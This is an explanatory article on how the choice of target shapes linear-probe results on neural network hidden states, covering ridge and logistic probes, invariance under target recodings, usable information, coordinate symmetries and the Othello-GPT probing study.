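# How the choice of probe target shapes interpretations of neural network hidden states

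## What does a linear probe measure, and what is its target?

A linear probe is a small statistical model, either a linear regression or a linear classifier, that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict a chosen quantity, called the *probe target*. The target might be the part of speech of a word, the truth of a statement, or the answer the network is about to give. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. If the probe predicts its target well on examples outside its training data, the activations carry information about the target that a weighted sum can extract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks and spends several pages on what a good score does not show.

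*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea to every layer of an image classifier and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points of a machine. Their target was the image class that the network had learned to predict, but they noted that any other set of labels could be used. They described inserting probes as a way to ask whether there is any information about factor "____" in this part of the model, where the factor that fills the blank is the probe's target.

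### What the probe reads

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out what happens next in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each layer computes two vectors from what it receives, one with an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and one with a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. The layer adds both to the vector that came in:

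$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

The vector at a token position is a running sum of everything the layers have contributed so far. Researchers call this sum the *residual stream*. A *hidden state*, written $h$ below, is the vector at one layer and one token position, typically a few thousand numbers long.

To predict the next token, the model multiplies its final hidden state by the *unembedding*, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a *logit*, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, the relevant quantity is the *logit margin*, the logit of YES minus the logit of NO. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, write it as $m = u^\top h_L$, where $h_L$ is the final hidden state after normalisation and $u$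 is the difference between the unembedding rows for YES and NO. The margin is therefore a linear function of the final hidden state, with weights taken from the model itself, whereas other probe targets are not guaranteed to be linear in that state.

### The probe in formulas

Take $n$ hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$ and a target value $y_i$ for each. For a numerical target the usual probe is a ridge regression. It predicts $\hat y_i = w^\top h_i + b$ and chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

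$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - w^\top h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The second term penalises large weights, which keeps the probe from fitting accidents of the training data. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} c, \qquad \Sigma = \mathrm{Cov}(h), \quad c = \mathrm{Cov}(h, y).$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary least squares, which multiplies the inverse covariance of the hidden states by their covariance with the target. The *probe direction* is the direction of the weight vector $w$ in the space of hidden states.

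In the formula, $\Sigma$ depends only on the model, the texts, the layer and the token position. Once these and $\lambda$ are fixed, the target can affect the weights only through $c$, which holds one number per coordinate of the hidden state. Two targets with the same $c$ therefore give the same direction, even if they mean different things.

The probe's score, $R^2$, depends on the target's variance as well as on $c$. It is the share of that variance that the probe predicts, calculated as one minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of the target's squared deviations from its mean. For unpenalised least squares on its own training data, $R^2$ equals $c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c / \mathrm{Var}(y)$. Studies report $R^2$ on held-out data, where it can be lower and even negative.

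When the target is a label, 0 or 1, the standard probe is logistic regression. It models the probability of label 1 as $1/(1+e^{-(w^\top h + b)})$ and picks the weights that make the observed labels most likely. (Alain and Bengio used the multiclass version.) Here $w$ has no closed formula, but a result similar to the earlier one holds. The labels enter the log-likelihood only through the sums $\sum y_i h_i$ and $\sum y_i$, which amount to the covariance $c$ and the share of positive examples.

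The usual score for a probe on a label is its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher probe output than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the outputs, so a probe can have an AUROC of 1 and still put every example on the same side of its decision threshold. A value far below 0.5 does not mean that information is missing, because, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) points out, reversing the order of the outputs changes an AUROC of $a$ to $1-a$.

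A simpler method, the *difference of means*, requires no fitting. It takes the average hidden state of the positive examples minus the average of the negatives, $\mu_1 - \mu_0$. If a share $p$ of the examples is positive, the covariance between the hidden state and the label is $c = p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, so the difference of means points in the same direction as $c$. Least squares multiplies $c$ by $\Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse covariance matrix of the hidden states. This shrinks the weight on directions in which the states vary a lot, and it can put weight on a coordinate only to cancel noise in another.

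### Six hidden states and two targets

Suppose a model produces a hidden state with two coordinates for each of six texts. The first probe target is the model's logit margin for each text, and the second is a toxicity rating from 0 to 5 that a human panel gave each text. All the numbers are invented.

| State | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Logit margin | Toxicity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
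| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | −2 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| E | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| F | −1 | 1 | −1 | 4 |

Each coordinate has variance 2, and the covariance between them is 1. Both probes share this $\Sigma$:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the margin, $c = (2, 1)$, and least squares gives $w = (1, 0)$ with $R^2 = 1$. The second coordinate gets no weight even though it covaries with the margin, because the first coordinate already predicts the margin exactly. For the toxicity rating, $c = (1, 2)$ and $w = (0, 1)$. The prediction is $3 + h_2$, which is right for C and F and off by one for the other four. The squared errors sum to 4 and the total sum of squares is 16, so $R^2 = 0.75$.

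With the same model and the same six states, the two targets gave directions at right angles and different scores. Margin and toxicity still correlate at 0.43 across the six texts, so the right angle doesn't mean that they are unrelated.

We can also replace the margin in the same table with the answer it implies, which is YES for A, B and C and NO for the rest. The difference of means now points along $(2, 1)$, while least squares on the same label still points along $(1, 0)$. Both directions separate the two answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.

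### Where targets come from

Probe targets differ in what determines their value. Some come from the model's own output, such as the logit margin, the probability of a token, or the answer the model gives. Others are facts about the world. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that probed language models for the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books. Labels that mark statements as true or false are also in this group. A target can also be a score assigned by people or another system, such as the toxicity score that human raters or a separate classifier give a text. Finally, a target can be a variable of the process that generated the data, such as the position of an object that a program drew into a picture, or the state of the board in a game of Othello when the network sees only the list of moves.

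A single input can supply several probe targets. Jayabahu built a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The model answers in a letter code that changes on every trial. He recorded four labels per trial: the bit, the answer the task prescribes, whether the prescribed letter comes first or second in the alphabet, and the model's actual answer. When the bit is 1 and the model is answering a rival, for example, the prescribed answer is 0. One could train a probe to predict any of the four labels from the same hidden state.

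The origin of a target affects how to interpret a probe's errors. If the target is the model's own margin, its value is correct by definition, and a poor score at some layer means that a linear probe cannot yet predict the output from that layer. If the target is a toxicity score, some of the error may come from the raters. If it is a fact about the world, the model may not have learned it. These categories overlap. For example, the secret bit in Jayabahu's game is both a variable of the generating process and the true answer to a question.

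### Four claims that rest on a probe score

Researchers draw at least four conclusions from a successful probe: that the hidden state contains the information, that the information lies along the probe's direction, that it appears at a particular layer, and that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about linear representation are well defined only relative to a given model, location, dataset and definition of the feature. For a probe, the target is that definition. Even with all of these fixed, the probe's score supports some of the four conclusions much more strongly than others.

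A high score on held-out data shows that the target is *linearly decodable*, meaning that a linear probe can predict it from the hidden state. It does not show that the network learned to represent the target. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reports a simulation in which a linear probe recovered two hidden variables almost perfectly from a network with random, untrained weights, once the network was about 100 units wide. The information came from the input, and the network had learned nothing about it. Baselines and control tasks are therefore needed to measure how well a probe can score even when the network has learned nothing about the target. A low score does not show that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot decode.

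A score alone can't support the claim about direction, because many directions can separate the same examples. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, compared three ways of estimating a direction in Llama-3.1-8B: difference of means, a variant that corrects for the covariance of the states, and logistic regression. All three separated the classes cleanly, but their directions differed greatly. The average absolute cosine between the first two was 0.022, where 1 would mean the same line and 0 a right angle. The closest pair, the corrected variant and logistic regression, reached 0.296.

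*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports a similar gap across 150 probes. The median cosine between the probe weights and the activation pattern (the weights multiplied by $\Sigma$) was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The pattern had a cosine of 0.99 with the difference of class means, which is expected from the least-squares formula because $\Sigma w = c$ when there is no penalty. The weights also shifted more with the choice of training questions than the class-mean difference did.

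Angles between directions also depend on the coordinates. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) shows that two models with identical outputs can have final hidden states that differ by an invertible linear map and a shift. Under such a change, a probe's weights change but its prediction for each input stays the same. In the six-state example, rescaling the states so that they vary equally in every direction moves the two probe directions from 90 to 60 degrees apart without changing either $R^2$. A probe direction can be used to predict the target, but the probe's $R^2$ is not enough to show that the network stores the target along that direction. Kutluozen and colleagues trained two versions of a network that both gave a probe $R^2$ of 1.000, but the target variables accounted for 99% of the variance of the features in one and 78% in the other.

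Claims about layers rest on a *layer profile*, a plot of the probe's score against the layer it reads. Alain and Bengio plotted one for ResNet-50, an image classifier. The probe's error on validation images fell at almost every step, from 0.99 at the input to 0.94 after the first block and 0.31 after the last. The class becomes easier to read with a linear classifier along the way, even though no layer can contain more information about the class than the layer before it.

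In a language model, a probe usually reads one token position, and attention can bring in information from other positions. Probe performance that rises across layers may therefore reflect new information reaching that position as well as recoding of information already there. Villuri and colleagues probed Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, for whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The AUROC stayed between 0.50 and 0.60 through layer 4 and levelled off at 0.95 to 0.96 by layer 16. These results show by which layer the answer is linearly decodable, but not which layer computed it.

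The score does not support the fourth claim, that the network uses the property. As Belinkov stresses, the network and the probe learn separately, and the probe's training takes no account of what the network does next with its hidden state. He describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where some property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' hidden states. Similarly, a probe on the small model that Villuri and colleagues tested separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, although the model answered YES all 1,200 times.

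To show use, researchers have to intervene. One method, amnesic probing, removes the probe direction from the hidden state by replacing $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and then checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Another, steering, adds a multiple of the direction and looks for the corresponding shift in output. Barez and colleagues recommend treating probe results as hypotheses for tests of this kind. The tests have gaps of their own. If behaviour stays the same after the removal, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere, and if it changes, the removal may have damaged something besides the target.

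## Which changes to the target leave a probe's result unchanged?

A temperature probe can predict degrees Celsius or Fahrenheit, and a word-frequency probe can predict the raw count or its logarithm. Switching from one to the other neither adds nor removes information. Some such changes leave a probe's direction, score and layer profile unchanged, but others can reduce $R^2$ from 1 to 0. In least squares and ridge probes, the target affects the weights only through $c$, its covariance with the hidden state.

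### Linear changes

Suppose a researcher multiplies a numerical target by a factor $r$ and adds a constant. The probe's intercept absorbs the constant, and $c$ becomes $rc$. Since $w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}c$, the weights become $rw$, so their direction stays the same, or reverses if $r$ is negative. The probe's errors and the target's deviations from its mean scale by the same factor, so $R^2$ doesn't change on training or held-out data. This is true at every layer, so the layer profile doesn't change either.

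The rule for ridge regression depends on its squared penalty, whereas the lasso penalises the absolute size of the weights. With the lasso, multiplying the target by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty by ten, so weights that were zero can become nonzero. Standardising the target before fitting avoids this problem.

Many targets have several components, such as the latitude and longitude of a city. The probe's weight matrix $W$ has one row per component, and replacing $y$ with $Ay$ plus a constant replaces $W$ with $AW$. If $A$ is invertible, the rows of $AW$ span the same subspace as the rows of $W$, but the individual rows may change direction. In the six-state example with invented logit margins and toxicity ratings, the probe directions were $(1, 0)$ for the margin and $(0, 1)$ for toxicity. If the targets are instead the sum and difference of margin and toxicity, the directions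 are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. An invertible change of targets therefore preserves findings about the probe's subspace but not findings about a single axis within it.

The score for such a target is often a pooled $R^2$, which adds up the squared errors of all components before dividing:

$$R^2_{\text{pooled}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \hat y_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar y \rVert^2}.$$

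In the six-state example, the squared errors sum to 0 for the margin and 4 for toxicity, and the squared deviations sum to 12 and 16, so the pooled $R^2$ is $1 - 4/28 = 0.86$. If the raters had scored toxicity from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 5, the pooled $R^2$ would be 0.75, although neither component's own $R^2$ would change, because the component with the larger scale dominates the sums. Only rotations, reflections and a scaling common to all components always preserve the pooled $R^2$, because they multiply the lengths of all errors and deviations by the same factor. Replacing margin and toxicity with their sum and difference is such a change. The sum and difference have separate $R^2$ values of 0.90 and 0.75, and the pooled value is still 0.86.

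Pooling can also change the shape of a layer profile. If one component becomes linearly decodable early in the network and another late, the pooled score can follow either profile, depending on the units in which the components are measured.

Swapping the two values of a label, so that 1 stands for false statements rather than true ones, is a linear change too, since it replaces $y$ by $1 - y$. Refitting the probe reverses the signs of its weights and leaves its AUROC unchanged. If the researcher instead keeps the old probe and evaluates it on the swapped labels, an AUROC of 0.9 becomes 0.1. Swapping the labels of only some examples, depending on a second variable, is not a linear change, so these results don't carry over to it.

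### Monotone changes

A monotone change to the target, such as taking logarithms, alters the spacing of its values but keeps their order. If the probe stays fixed, scores that depend only on order don't change. These include rank correlation, and AUROC if the researcher transforms the cut-off for positive examples in the same way. $R^2$ changes because it depends on distances. Refitting the probe can also change its direction, because the covariance of $h$ with $\log y$ need not be a multiple of its covariance with $y$.

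For example, suppose a two-dimensional hidden state is at each corner of the unit square equally often. The target is a word count, which is 1 at $(0,0)$, 10 at $(1,0)$, 100 at $(0,1)$ and 1,000 at $(1,1)$. Its base-10 logarithm equals $h_1 + 2h_2$, so a least-squares probe for the logarithm has weights $(1, 2)$ and an $R^2$ of 1.

On the square the two coordinates are uncorrelated, so each weight is the target's average where that coordinate is 1 minus its average where it is 0. For the raw count, the weight on $h_1$ is $505 - 50.5 = 454.5$, and the weight on $h_2$ is 544.5. This direction is 13 degrees from $(1, 2)$, and $R^2$ is 0.72. Both probes still rank the four states in the right order.

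### When a refitted probe keeps its direction

Statisticians have met the same problem in regression. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, point out that analysts often don't know the precise functional form that connects an outcome to its predictors. There is a theorem about when this does not matter for the direction. Balabdaoui, Durot and Jankowski (2016), in *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model*, trace the estimator behind it to work by Brillinger in 1983. Applied to probes, it needs two assumptions:

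1. The target depends on the hidden state only through one projection $s = \beta^\top h$, plus noise that is independent of $h$. The form of this dependence can be anything, so $y = f(s, \varepsilon)$ for an arbitrary function $f$.
2. The average hidden state among examples with the same $s$ is a linear function of $s$.

Under these assumptions, least squares with unlimited data gives $w = \kappa\beta$, where $\kappa = \mathrm{Cov}(s, y)/\mathrm{Var}(s)$.

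The proof is short. Shift the hidden states so that their mean is zero. Assumption 2 then means that $E[h \mid s] = s\,v$ for some fixed vector $v$. Multiplying both sides by $s$ and averaging gives $\Sigma\beta = \mathrm{Var}(s)\,v$, so $v = \Sigma\beta/\mathrm{Var}(s)$. By assumption 1, once $s$ is known, the hidden state carries no further information about $y$. Therefore

$$c = E[h\,y] = E\big[E[h \mid s]\,E[y \mid s]\big] = v\,E[s\,y] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}\,\Sigma\beta = \kappa\,\Sigma\beta .$$

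Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives $w = \kappa\beta$. The function $f$ appears only in the number $\kappa$, so replacing the target with its logarithm or square root changes the weight vector's length but not its direction.

Assumption 2 holds when the hidden states have an elliptically symmetric distribution, in which the surfaces of equal density are ellipsoids. The Gaussian is the best-known case. *The Lagrange approach in the monotone single index model* (Groeneboom, 2018) illustrates the theorem with three independent Gaussian predictors and an outcome equal to the cube of their projection onto one direction, plus noise. Linear regression fits the cubic curve badly, but its estimated direction still converges to the correct one as the sample grows. In 1,000 simulated samples of 200 points each, however, its estimates were clearly less accurate than those of most methods that also estimated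 the curve.

*Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) extended the result from least squares to any convex loss, including that of logistic regression, as long as the average loss has a minimum. Convexity is enough because, for any weight vector $w$, replacing the prediction $w^\top h$ with its average among examples with the same $s$ cannot raise the expected loss. By assumption 2, this average is linear in $s$, so a probe that points along $\beta$ can produce it. Some multiple of $\beta$ is therefore at least as good as any other weight vector.

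With a ridge penalty, the weights become $\kappa(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma\beta$ and generally don't point along $\beta$. But for a given $\lambda$, they point the same way for every $f$ with a positive $\kappa$, so the direction still doesn't depend on the scale of the target. If the researcher tunes $\lambda$ separately for each version of the target, the direction can change.

The theorem also applies to layer profiles. If the target and hidden state are jointly Gaussian, transforming the target multiplies $R^2$ by the same factor at every layer, the squared correlation between the old and new targets. The profile therefore gets lower but keeps its shape. A claim about the layer at which the score reaches half of its maximum would still hold, but a claim based on a fixed cut-off, such as the first layer with an $R^2$ above 0.5, might not.

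### When the theorem fails

The theorem fails when the hidden states form clusters. At the corners of the unit square, $s = h_1 + 2h_2$ takes a different value at each corner, and as $s$ goes from 0 to 3, $h_1$ goes 0, 1, 0, 1. Since $h_1$ is not a linear function of $s$, assumption 2 does not hold, and the probe's direction changed when the target changed from the logarithm to the raw count.

With only a few distinct states, the direction may not be unique, which is why Balabdaoui and colleagues restrict their version of the theorem to continuous distributions. On the square, the count is an increasing function of $h_1 + 2h_2$, but also of $h_1 + 1.2h_2$ and any other projection that ranks the corners in the same order. Calling $(1, 2)$ the frequency direction therefore depends on a choice of scale as well as on the states.

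A target that depends on two or more projections violates assumption 1, and the probe's direction can change even if the hidden states are Gaussian. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent standard Gaussian coordinates and let the target be $s_1 + s_2^3$. Least squares gives the coordinates weights of 1 and 3. If the researcher records only whether the target is positive, the weights become about equal. The second coordinate's large weight came mostly from a few extreme values, which the binary label no longer distinguishes from moderate ones. Human ratings plausibly have this structure. For instance, a toxicity score may depend on both insults and threats, so the mixture that a probe finds could depend on the rating scale.

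The result is also uninformative if the target is uncorrelated with the projection $s$, because $\kappa$ is then 0. This happens when the states are Gaussian and the target measures distance from their midpoint, such as how extreme an opinion is regardless of its side. The contributions from positive and negative values of $s$ then cancel, and the probe's weights are zero apart from sampling noise. $\kappa$ cannot be 0 when the target's average at each value of $s$ increases with $s$, because the target and $s$ then always correlate.

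Yi, Wang and colleagues (2015) show in *Optimal linear estimation under unknown nonlinear transform* that the direction can be recoverable even when $\kappa$ is 0. They take pairs of examples with different labels and compute the covariance of the differences between the paired predictors. For standard Gaussian predictors, $\beta$ can be identified as an eigenvector of the resulting matrix unless a particular combination of moments is zero. One of their examples is a label that is positive whenever the projection is far from zero, whether above or below. A linear probe for this label would fail, even though the label depends on only one direction in the state.

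Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem describes an infinite sample. Balabdaoui and colleagues report that for Gaussian predictors the error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $n$ the number of examples. Hidden states often have several thousand coordinates, so with a few thousand examples, sampling error alone should change the probe somewhat between refits. The angle between two probes fitted to the same target on different halves of the data is a sensible comparison.

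### Thresholds

Researchers often turn a numerical target into a label by choosing a cut-off, for example by calling every text with a toxicity score above 0.5 toxic. This change is monotone, but it discards the differences between values on the same side of the cut-off. On the unit square, the label "at least 100" is positive only at $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. It therefore equals $h_2$, and least squares gives weights $(0, 1)$ with an $R^2$ of 1. This direction is about 27 degrees from the one for the logarithm. Other cut-offs on the same count give other directions.

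| Target on the unit square | Least-squares weights | Angle to $(1, 2)$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the count | (1, 2) | 0° | 1 |
| Raw count | (454.5, 544.5) | 13° | 0.72 |
| Count at least 10 | (0.5, 0.5) | 18° | 0.67 |
| Count at least 100 | (0, 1) | 27° | 1 |
| Count at least 1,000 | (0.5, 0.5) | 18° | 0.67 |

The refitted probe has an AUROC of 1 for all three labels, so a researcher could not tell from the score that the cut-off has changed the direction. A researcher who used only the label "at least 100" would wrongly conclude that $h_1$ has nothing to do with word frequency.

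When hidden states are Gaussian, a cut-off distorts the probe's direction far less. Yi and colleagues treat labels produced by a cut-off, with or without noise, as a case of the single-projection model, so the theorem applies and least squares finds the same direction for the label as for the underlying number. However, the $R^2$ is lower for the label. If a probe predicts the number perfectly, the $R^2$ is $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, for a label that splits the examples in half, 0.22 for one that marks the top 5%, and 0.07 for one that marks the top 1%. The AUROC is 1 in all three cases. A low $R^2$ for a rare label can therefore result from the cut-off rather than the hidden state.

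When labels come from a noise-free cut-off and a linear probe can separate them perfectly, scaling up the separating weights always lowers the logistic regression loss. The average loss then lacks the minimum that Li and Duan's result requires. In practice, a penalty or early stopping keeps the weights finite, and this choice can affect the probe's direction.

### Invertible recodings

Linear and strictly monotone changes are both invertible, meaning that one can recover the old target from the new one. Invertibility alone does not guarantee that a linear probe's result will stay the same. Let $a$ and $b$ be two independent features that take the values $+1$ and $-1$ equally often. The pair $(a, b)$ carries the same information as the pair $(ab, b)$, because multiplying $ab$ by $b$ gives $a$. The product $ab$ is $+1$ when the features agree and $-1$ when they differ, so it is the negation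 of exclusive-or, with $+1$ for true and $-1$ for false.

Now suppose the hidden state is $h = (a, b)$. A linear probe reads $a$ with weights $(1, 0)$ and an $R^2$ of 1. For the target $ab$, the covariances are

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a, ab) = E[a^2 b] = E[b] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(b, ab) = E[a b^2] = E[a] = 0 .$$

So $c = 0$, the weights are zero, and $R^2$ is 0, even though the state determines $ab$. A linear classifier that thresholds $a + b$ can classify three of the four combinations correctly, but no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ has an AUROC above 0.5.

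A linear probe tests whether the coding of the target matches the coding of the state, not whether the target is a natural variable. If the network had stored $(ab, b)$ instead, the probe would predict $ab$ perfectly, and its $R^2$ for $a$ would be 0.

Lee and Kondor tested this case with a linear probe and a quadratic probe, which can also use squares and products of coordinates. They embedded two such features in 64 dimensions by a random affine map (a linear map plus a shift) and measured how well each probe could predict whether the features were equal. Over five runs, balanced accuracy averaged 0.501 for the linear probe and 1.000 for the quadratic probe. They also built tasks that require polynomials of degree 2 to 8. On each task, a probe of the required degree was correct on at least 98.5% of held-out points, while a probe one degree lower stayed at chance.

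Subject-verb agreement is also a product. A singular subject needs a singular verb and a plural subject a plural one, so agreement is the product of the two words' grammatical numbers. Lee and Kondor trained linear probes on the hidden states of the two words in three small Pythia models and combined the probe outputs in different ways. In the largest model, a linear combination predicted agreement with an AUROC of 0.755, and a product of two weighted sums reached 0.955. An unrestricted quadratic reached only 0.872 because it overfitted the training data. Lee and Kondor paired words from different sentences, which the model never had to compare, so the experiment doesn't show that Pythia lacks a linear code for agreement.

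The zero for $ab$ depends on balanced data. If $b$ is $+1$ in 90% of the examples, $ab$ usually equals $a$, and a linear probe trained on $ab$ gets an $R^2$ of 0.64 and an AUROC of 0.9 by using $a$ alone. It fails on the examples where $b$ is $-1$. Similar imbalance may explain another result of Lee and Kondor. They defined a policy mismatch as a model complying with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one, which is again an exclusive-or. A linear combination of a risk score and a refusal score still had an AUROC of 0.906, compared with 0.976 for the product form. If the combinations of risk and refusal had been equally common and symmetric, the linear AUROC would have been near 0.5.

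Such recodings are easy to make without noticing. In Jayabahu's game with an ally and a rival, the prescribed answer is the secret bit multiplied by a variable that is $+1$ for the ally and $-1$ for the rival. In the board game Othello, labelling a piece by whether it belongs to the player to move, rather than by colour, multiplies the piece's colour by that player's colour, with both coded as $\pm 1$.

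Recoding the target can change a probe's layer profile. Suppose a network receives $a$ and $b$ and computes their product halfway through. The profile for $a$ would be high from the first layer, while the profile for $ab$ would jump in the middle. The information about $ab$ was already available at the first layer, and the jump marks where the network put it into a linear form.

### Usable information

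Mutual information, the usual measure of how much one variable reveals about another, is the average number of bits by which seeing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the target. It doesn't change under any invertible recoding of the target. In the example above, the state holds one bit about each of $a$ and $ab$, so mutual information can't explain why a probe succeeds on one and fails on the other.

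In 2020, Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that can, under the name *usable information*. It depends on a set $\mathcal V$ of permitted predictors, which for a probe would be all linear ones. The measure compares the best prediction in $\mathcal V$ that ignores the hidden state with the best one that uses it:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to y) = \min_{q \in \mathcal V} E[-\log_2 q(y)] \;-\; \min_{q \in \mathcal V} E[-\log_2 q(y \mid h)] .$$

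Here $q(y)$ is the probability that the predictor assigns to the value that occurs, so each term is an average surprise in bits. If no predictor attains the minimum, the definition uses the limit instead. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains only logistic regressions, the state $(a, b)$ has one usable bit about $a$ and none about $ab$. Letting the predictors also use the product $ab$ raises the usable information about $ab$ to one bit.

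For predictors that assume a linear mean and Gaussian error with a fitted variance, usable information equals $-\tfrac12 \log_2(1 - R^2)$. The toxicity probe in the six-state example has an $R^2$ of 0.75, so it extracts one bit of usable information. Linearly rescaling the target does not change this value, but taking the target's logarithm generally does, even though mutual information stays the same.

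Usable information can increase with depth, as it did in Alain and Bengio's image classifier, even though mutual information with the target, taken over all token positions together, cannot. This is because a layer may turn a product into a coordinate that a linear predictor can read. A layer profile therefore plots usable information for one family of probes and one coding of the target, and it can change if either does.

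### Changes to the coordinates of the hidden state

A researcher chooses how to code the target, but training determines the coordinates of the hidden state, partly by accident. Lee and Kondor consider the last layer of two models that give every input the same logits. The models have final hidden states $h(x)$ and $h_*(x)$ of the same dimension $d$, and unembeddings $U$ and $U_*$, so $U_* h_*(x) = U h(x)$. They prove that if the hidden states $h(x)$ span the whole space and both unembeddings have rank $d$, so that neither ignores any direction, then the two models' hidden states can differ only by an invertible linear map.

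Because $U_*$ has $d$ columns and rank $d$, it has a left inverse. Multiplying both sides of $U_* h_*(x) = U h(x)$ by this left inverse gives $h_*(x) = B\,h(x)$ for a fixed matrix $B$. Substituting this back gives $U_* B\,h(x) = U h(x)$ for every input, and since the states span the space, $U_* B = U$. Since $U$ has rank $d$, $B$ must be invertible. If the last layer also has bias terms, they can compensate for a shift of the hidden states, and the relation becomes an affine map. Lee and Kondor also prove that models with nearly equal outputs have nearly aligned states, with an error that depends on how well conditioned the unembedding is.

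They argue that a family of probes should be stable under such maps. If a probe can compute some score from one model's hidden states, the family should contain a probe that computes the same score from the other's. Otherwise a property could seem readable in one model and not in the other although their states hold the same information. By their classification theorem, the stable families that are finite-dimensional linear spaces of continuous functions are exactly the sets of all polynomials up to some degree, apart from the family that contains only the zero function. Degree 0 gives constants, degree 1 gives linear probes with an intercept, and degree 2 gives quadratic probes.

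The function $e^{h_1}$ illustrates why the family can contain only polynomials. If the family contained it, the family would also have to contain $e^{2h_1}$, $e^{3h_1}$ and so on, because stretching the first coordinate produces them. None of these is a weighted sum of the others, so the family would need infinitely many dimensions. Stretching a polynomial, however, only changes its coefficients, and shifting it produces no terms of a higher degree.

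Requiring finite dimension keeps a probe from being flexible enough to fit almost any target. This makes the linear probe a principled choice, though not the only one, since quadratic probes also qualify and can read $ab$. The theorem also doesn't determine which target to use.

Restricting a probe can make its result depend on the coordinates used for the hidden states. Lee and Kondor fitted quadratic probes to a synthetic target in 64 dimensions, then applied 20 random affine maps to the states. The full quadratic probe, rewritten for the new coordinates, gave the same scores to within about $10^{-11}$. A sparse probe limited to the 50 terms chosen in the original coordinates fell to an average $R^2$ of −18.3. Ridge and lasso penalties also depend on the coordinates. Rotating the states doesn't affect a ridge probe's predictions, but stretching one coordinate reduces the penalty for relying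 on it, which can change the predictions.

The equivalence theorem applies only to the last layer, where the unembedding ties the hidden states to the logits. Lee and Kondor note that the symmetries of middle layers may be weaker, richer or only approximate. Two models could always produce the same outputs even if one encodes a feature in its middle layers as $a$ and the other as $ab$. A linear probe for $a$ would then succeed in the first model and fail in the second, even if both also encoded $b$ and so had the same information.

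## Can the same variable look absent under one coding and present under another?

In the examples with $a$ and $ab$, we knew from the start which of the two the hidden state contained. We don't know this for a trained network, and a researcher who picks the wrong coding can conclude that the network has no linear representation of a variable when it does. This happened with a model of the board game Othello. Research on how language models encode numbers has the opposite problem, because probes for several different codings of a number all seem to succeed.

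### Black, white or empty

In Othello, two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can therefore change squares far from it.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 512-dimensional hidden states, to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves and never gave it a board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained without one of the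 four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

Li and colleagues tested whether the hidden states contained the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with error rates of 20.4% to 23.1% depending on the layer, compared with 26.7% to 28.9% on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks with one hidden layer, got the error down to 1.7% at the seventh layer. On the random network they did hardly better than the linear probes, so their extra flexibility alone could not explain the low error on the trained network.

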